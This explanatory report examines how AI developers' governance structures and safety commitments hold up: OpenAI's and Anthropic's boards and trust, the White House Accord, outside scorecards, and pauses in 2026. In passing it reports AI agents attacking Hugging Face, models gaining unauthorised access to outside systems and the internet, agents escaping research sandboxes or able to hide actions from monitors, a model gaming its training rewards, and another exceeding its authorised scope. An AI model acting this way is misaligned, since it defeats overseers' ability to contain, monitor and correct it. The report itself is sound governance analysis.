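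The committee also depends on the information it receives. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive, but this helps little when the executives themselves don't know about a problem, as with the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Neither state required the committee to publish its decisions, so it is unclear whether it caused the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra or has ever stopped anything.

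### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before designing their own structure, and they wanted one that could protect a mission without frightening investors. During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was setting up its trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could happen.

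Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but no charity controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty is weaker than OpenAI's rule on safety, because directors must always give shareholders' financial interests some weight. Enforcement is also weaker. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors strike the balance, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

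The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make up for this. It has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. When one leaves, the others choose a replacement in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it elect and remove certain directors. It chose one of five directors in late 2023 and can now choose four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Trust itself can't dismiss the chief executive or stop a model. If the trustees thought Anthropic was behaving recklessly, they would have to elect directors who agreed, and those directors would have to act.

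| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the public purpose against investors' and other interests |
| Who chooses most directors | The nonprofit's board | The Trust |
| Who outside management can halt a release | The Safety and Security Committee | The board; the Trust only through directors |
| Who can enforce the purpose from outside | Two attorneys general | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

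Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust some direct influence. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief it regularly. This partly fills a gap, since the policy otherwise requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

The rules for these reviews are fairly strict. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see the report with only legally required redactions. Anthropic can't stop them from criticising the company, as long as they keep its secrets. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide first and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could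 arrive five weeks after the decision, when customers may already be using the model. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, and may later require this.

The policy lets the Trust request a review without publicity, so outsiders may never learn whether it has done so. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the Trust's advice, even when the company rejects it. The board must consult the Trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and the public record doesn't show whether the trustees agreed or objected.

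### Who can overrule the Trust

From the start, a supermajority of shareholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. Lawyers writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance saw this as a safeguard in case the trustees behaved badly (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It also meant that the Trust could constrain the company only while too few shareholders wanted to change it.

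Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 under a new structure that gives ordinary shareholders very little power. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees have a class of shares that carry votes on only a few questions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

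At OpenAI in 2023, staff and a popular founder defeated the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given much the same group a formal vote. The formal structure would then reflect more accurately who holds power, and would probably be more stable. It would also mean the Trust can protect the mission from investors much better than from the people who run the company. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks chosen for good governance in general rather than for expertise in AI safety.

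The founders' control can end. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would then face no rival of this kind, about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three.

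Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't mention the committee, so the committee, unlike OpenAI's, has no published power to halt a release. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose new board candidates. Anthropic used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that chooses them.

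### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares must warn buyers about risks, and these warnings can reveal how a company expects to behave. Anthropic told investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The company also warned that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure.

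These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to be cautious, but they make caution legally safer, since a shareholder who loses money on a delayed model can hardly complain of being misled. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that it treated slowing the frontier as something for the whole industry to do together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sounded much firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. For now this promise rests on his word, because version 3.4 of the safety policy contains no such general promise.

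Spending commitments can also put financial pressure on a company, as shareholder votes can. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It owes about $70 billion of this within twelve months and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more by selling shares. Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the company would still have to pay its suppliers even if no shareholder could vote against the pause.

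### Google and xAI

Google and xAI changed what they stood for more easily, because they needed no outside approval. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a project that used AI to analyse military drone footage, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025 and promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Two senior executives justified this by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The deletion changed which customers Google could serve without breaking its word, so it reached the company's marketing strategy, another core feature.

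Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Anthropic's. The company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its own mission. Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had dropped this legal duty until journalists reported it in August 2025, whereas a deleted word at OpenAI caused alarm even though the legal purpose stayed the same. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose 2026 stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

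### The White House Accord

The most recent attempt to bring boards into safety covers all these companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets them out:

1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
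2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

A company could set up the first three layers without changing who makes decisions. The fourth would reach the core if the committee could hold back a model until managers had fixed the problem. OpenAI's committee already has that power. Giving a committee the same power would be a much larger change at a company controlled by one person, as Meta is by Mark Zuckerberg, though a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who use it.

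The Accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the audits and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is fair because an auditor has an obvious reason to be lenient with a company that picks and pays it. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point, as its reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

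In early December the signatories were still setting dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. As CNA reports it, the statement does not name any company that had already put all four layers in place. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety before the meeting, but those committees could not review an outside audit until one had been done.

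Federal law might still give the Accord some force. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company could be charged with deception if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

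## What outside assessments show about whether commitments are kept

Until independent auditors start work, outsiders have to judge AI companies mostly by what the companies publish, so promises to publish something are the easiest to check. Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not published one, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Both still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

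Broken commitments are rarely this easy to see, because most commitments concern what happens inside a company. Their wording is also often so vague that a researcher has to decide what would count as keeping them.

### How sixteen companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether companies had kept the eight commitments of 2023, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, met four indicators,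 or 13%.

These scores are best treated as a historical baseline because they predate the American state laws on frameworks, most revisions of the frameworks, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. If Tarnfield let only five engineers handle its model weights but told nobody, because a description of its security could help a thief, it would score zero. Such secrecy probably explains part of the worst result, an average of 17% for the security of model weights, with eleven companies at zero. (The average is 23% in the paper's detailed table, where Palantir has full marks instead of the zero shown in the summary.) Some of the sixteen companies also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. But the need for secrecy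 doesn't fully excuse the low scores, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security practices.

A point may also be weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks on the four indicators for watermarking them, and four was Apple's total across all indicators. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

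Two of the researchers scored every company independently and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled these disagreements by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which does not make clear, for instance, how much a company must do to "advance privacy".

The individual indicators reveal more about the core of the companies than the totals do. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. But only Google and Inflection published evidence that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. Both described safety assessments as part of preparing a launch, and let the teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest total but did not meet this indicator. Other companies may have given their teams similar powers without saying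 so, but the pattern is what we would expect if companies find it easier to report than to share authority.

### Who has authority, according to the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, looked at authority in more detail. They scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, and gave firm promises more credit than hedged ones. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

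Low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come largely from industries such as nuclear power. It is fairer to compare companies with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied whichever framework was best on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is largest for governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other companies |
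|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve score at least 50% |
| A committee that advises on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver score 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score zero |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Nine score zero |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score zero |

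Most companies explain how they will decide whether to develop or release a model, but few name anyone whose job is to challenge the decision or check it afterwards. Among the exceptions, OpenAI's committee can only advise, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is meant to make risky decisions or to check other people's. None of the twelve frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

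Stelling and colleagues argue that a promise by one company is evidence against claims that the same promise would be impractical for others. The argument is stronger for a promise to name a risk officer than for a promise to let that officer stop a launch, because a company can publish the second promise without finding out how hard it is to keep.

The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. A company could score well by writing a detailed framework and ignoring it, or score badly because its framework is short, even if it is careful in practice. xAI, for instance, had promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without a report on the model. Companies also earn points for having a process, whether or not it is any good, so a threshold set too high to catch anything could still earn points. SaferAI helped to write the framework of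 G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

### Whether companies are improving

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their promises. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew about, and the overall grade is the average across areas.

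Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December 2025, which covered all of these companies except Mistral. Since then, only Meta has improved, from a D to a D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have kept the same grades. Z.ai has fallen to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from a D to an F. OpenAI, which previously had a C+, is borderline, with a C in the table of grades and a C+ in the text.

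These changes are small, and the assessment also changed a little. The Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. Reviewers can also weigh the evidence in an area as they like, so two of them could give different grades for the same evidence.

The grades also measure more than whether companies keep their commitments. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which these companies had not promised to do. Another is whether it answered the Institute's survey. Mistral did not answer, and later objected that the index does not suit companies like itself that let users download and modify their models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

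The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades where the comments compare a policy with the company's record. The reviewers judged the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies, though some of this evidence is allegation. Even the best policies included almost nothing on how the company would investigate a complaint, which is when an employee would find out whether the policy works.

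The index also reveals gaps in testing. For the flagship models that the Institute assessed, none of the nine companies had run a trial like Tarnfield's, which measures how much a model helps real people. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using the model for some time before outside testers finished. A promise to test before release would permit this, although a model can also cause harm inside a company. Tests may also have become less informative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a company could run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability.

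Companies also seem to have become less open, which makes all of these assessments harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how those models are built and used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

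Much of the rise and fall may come from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which prompted many new disclosures. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and added companies that had never taken part. Rankings are less sensitive to such changes, and among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. The researchers also found some direct reversals. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

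Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, like the Chinese online retailer that aimed only to avoid being last. If so, publishing rankings can improve the lowest-ranked companies without giving the others much reason to change.

More companies have frameworks than in 2023, but there is little sign that their openness or overall safety practice has improved since 2024. The three sources that suggest a decline are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered their opinion of several companies because those companies had weakened their frameworks, so the grades partly repeat what a comparison of the framework texts had already shown.

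### Whether the promise made the difference

Even a perfect score on the White House commitments would not show that the commitments had changed anything. Suppose Tarnfield started attacking its own models in 2021 to find flaws, promised the White House in 2023 that it would do this, and was still doing it in 2024. Wang and colleagues would correctly give it the point, although the promise had no effect.

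The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues think the gap probably arose because the first companies' existing practices matched the commitments better, rather than because those companies signed early. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice are slightly more open than those that did not, but more open companies may have been readier to sign.

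To measure the effect of a promise, a researcher needs to know what companies did before and after making it, and what similar companies did without making one. Suppose outside experts tested Tarnfield's models for 200 hours in the year before its promise and 500 hours in the year after, an increase of 300 hours. If testing at a rival that promised nothing rose from 150 hours to 400 over the same period, Tarnfield would probably have added about 250 hours anyway, so the promise would account for about 50.

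This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that testing at the two companies would have grown by the same amount without the promise. The estimate of 50 hours for the promise's effect is still too high if Tarnfield made the promise because it had already hired more testers, and too low if the rival increased its testing only to keep up with Tarnfield.

Nobody has published such a comparison for AI commitments, and it would be hard to do well. Almost every leading American developer signed the White House commitments, so there are few similar companies to compare them with. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither these nor the Seoul commitments, but they work under Chinese law and differ from American developers in many other ways. Apple signed late, which allows a rough comparison, but only with one company.

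Researchers could supply the missing baseline by scoring archived documents from June 2023 on the same 30 indicators. This would show which practices companies had disclosed before they promised them. But a company's score could still rise without any change in practice if the promise led it to publicise work it was already doing.

### The chemical industry's experiment

Researchers have made a better comparison in the chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the first years, no outside body checked whether they did, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

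Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined the programme, so the same kind of data existed for members and non-members from before the programme began. They used records from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by roughly 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

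Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. Once it was running, members improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates more slowly. An assessment that looked only at members could have credited the programme with improvements happening across the industry.

Two later studies complicate this result. Using data from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger concluded in 2013 that taking part had raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Their companion study the same year, however, estimated that taking part had cut accidents by roughly two thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and interrupts production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. The programme may have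 worked where keeping the promise was already in members' interest.

If so, AI companies might keep their commitments on containment much better than those on misuse, at least where the law does not make them pay for the harm. A model that escapes from a test environment embarrasses its developer and may damage its systems, as an accident would. When a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, as it does with pollution. Anthropic's work on its jailbreak filter is some evidence against this prediction, because the filter mainly protects outsiders.

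The comparison has other limits. Responsible Care had neither fines nor compulsory outside checks when King and Lenox studied it, although the association later required independent certification. California's fines now give AI companies a reason to comply that the chemical companies lacked. Researchers could also compare thousands of plants and measure their emissions by weight, whereas there are few frontier developers and no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is.

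AI also lacks the compulsory records that made the chemical studies possible. If governments required every large developer to report the same facts about testing, security and incidents, researchers could compare companies that later make promises and companies that do not. Such records would come too late to show what the 2023 commitments changed, but they could provide a baseline for the White House Accord's audits and any stricter promises that follow.

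## What developers did when keeping a commitment was expensive

Without compulsory records, the best evidence about AI companies is what they did when safety required them to give something up. Any company can publish a report just to look responsible, but few would stop training their best model for that reason.

A developer may make an expensive safety decision for reasons unrelated to its commitments. If Tarnfield delays its model by six weeks because its framework requires a better filter, it has kept a commitment when doing so was expensive. But if the delay is due to a regulator opening an investigation, the framework may have had nothing to do with it. For each case we therefore need to ask whether a published commitment called for the action beforehand, what the action cost, whether an incident, a regulator or a planned share sale could explain it, and whether the change lasted.

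Most of the cases date from 2026. That summer, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests, and both companies slowed parts of their work.

### The filter Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 is the clearest example of a commitment that came before other reasons to act. Its policy had committed it to stronger safeguards against such misuse since 2023, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get them. No accident had forced Anthropic to act, California had not yet passed its law, and the company's share sale was eighteen months away.

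The filter used computing power as well as the staff time Karnofsky described. Early in 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that an improved prototype made the model about 24% more expensive to run and caused it to refuse roughly four more requests per thousand. The figures for the version that went into service may be different.

The filter was still in place when Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026. Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the standard's security requirements in the month they took effect.

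### OpenAI's most demanding clause

OpenAI faced a harder test with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

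OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily, so there is no sign that a regulator ordered the slowdown.

The framework had called for a response like this, though perhaps a weaker one than some reports suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level. But the text OpenAI published in 2025 requires only sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI may continue work whenever it judges its own safeguards good enough.

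In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It began the release two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, until 28 August. Many other jobs waited while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no monetary figure.

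OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% overhead only to the model activity it covers. If Tarnfield spent 30% of its computing power on such activity, the monitoring would increase the company's total computing use by 6%. But unlike a delay, which happens once, the overhead continues for as long as the rule is in force.

The restrictions also affected what OpenAI sold. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities; a wider programme for defenders was to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests made through jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It gave something up by knowingly selling a more irritating product, although it also said that there was more friction than it "ultimately"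 intended.

### Three stops in three months

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and that it used the time to strengthen its training systems. Yet Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is plausible for the Astra controls but harder to accept for the pause, given OpenAI's own account. The pause also seems to have begun before anyone at OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, in which case the Critical clause can't have caused it.

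Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety. By that measure OpenAI restarted too early, because about three weeks after the big run resumed, a research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI again stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

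The second stop lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some of them succeeded. The company fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

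OpenAI set these conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. It did not announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

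OpenAI's nonprofit could have influenced these decisions about when to stop and restart, because its safety committee can require safeguards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of how OpenAI restructured, argues that the state attorneys general secured commitments covering exactly such decisions. It sees early signs that the nonprofit's oversight is falling short. If the committee did intervene, publishing that fact would strengthen OpenAI's case.

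In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for improving on this. The framework's condition for releasing dangerous models probably called for the delay. But OpenAI also had other reasons to delay. It was under investigation and preparing to sell shares, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been reckless even for a company without a framework. We can't yet tell whether OpenAI will hold the model back until it reliably stays within scope or sell it behind stronger filters.

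### What Anthropic stopped, before and after its incidents

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff came before its incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, alongside the summer's pauses, that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of the effort to early April. Some researchers who trained new models also moved, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months on average, Anthropic gave up nearly 40 engineer-years of product work.

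Anthropic's safety policy did not require this, although its roadmap contained non-binding security goals. Anthropic says it acted because its models had become worth stealing and its defences had not kept up. Better security protects the public from stolen models, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in safety might have made the same decision.

Changes to training in the same months are more interesting because they affected basic technology. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month because staff were creating them faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments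 as faulty and put them back only after repairs.

Anthropic made these decisions without an outside scandal prompting them, and the new checks outlasted the freeze. Commercial motives could also explain part of this, since a model that cheats at its exercises is likely to be a worse product. The checks also had gaps, as human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the July incidents.

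After those incidents, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test had resumed under new rules, along with most of the training, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require these pauses, so the incidents are the obvious explanation. A share sale planned for the autumn gave Anthropic another reason to avoid further incidents.

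| Action | Did a published commitment call for it? | Known cost | What else could explain it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Yes | Computing power, staff time, blocked questions | Nothing obvious | The filter did; the security standard became narrower |
| Anthropic's transfer of engineers, April 2026 | No | About 150 engineers; most new features | Protecting its own property | Staff went back; the new controls stayed |
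| Anthropic's halted tests and training, summer 2026 | No | Several weeks of some training | The incidents; a coming share sale | Mostly resumed, with more monitoring |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced August 2026 | Not clearly | Two weeks of training on its latest models | The Hugging Face incident | Training resumed; stricter security stayed |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes | Weeks of delay; fewer customers for cyber features | The same incident made them more urgent | So far, but OpenAI plans to widen access |
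| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Only in general terms | 11 days of frontier training and internal use | A new incident | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Probably | A product planned for October | Investigations; a planned share sale | Unclear |

The companies supplied nearly all the facts in this table. They had good reason to publicise their restraint, and outsiders would seldom hear of a delay that a company considered and rejected.

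### Cheaper promises that companies missed

Developers have also missed commitments that would have taken very little effort to keep. One of the White House commitments, for example, was to report on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later, with little detail. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, the usual report on a model's tests and safeguards, and said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier.

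xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It let the deadline of 10 May pass without public comment and published the framework on 20 August. Its report on Grok 4 appeared the same day, six weeks after the model.

Google and OpenAI defended themselves by interpreting the wording of their commitments. A promise to report on significant models, or to report at release, is easy to keep if the company decides which models are significant or what counts as a release.

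A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that this can happen with a more serious commitment. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as "High" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at this level, and had therefore broken California's new law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had found no sign in its tests that this model could. If a company is allowed to decide what an unclear clause means after it has built the model, even a legally binding framework can require much less than readers thought.

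OpenAI skipped a report in 2025 that would have taken some staff a few weeks, but in 2026 it twice stopped training its best models. These cases complicate Hermle and Leicht's argument from money, which implies that developers would keep cheap promises and break expensive ones. Timing explains part of the difference, since the law and public attention had both changed in between.

Self-interest probably explains more, as it apparently did for the chemical companies in Responsible Care. A missing report did OpenAI little harm, but another escaped model could have led to lawsuits.

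### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Keeping these promises would carry a different kind of risk, because evaluators might publish something embarrassing or reveal a trade secret.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public.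 Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators published.

METR used this access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement without being able to check it, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

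The findings could soon make one of Anthropic's remaining commitments hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold triggers the outside review and the conditional promises to delay.

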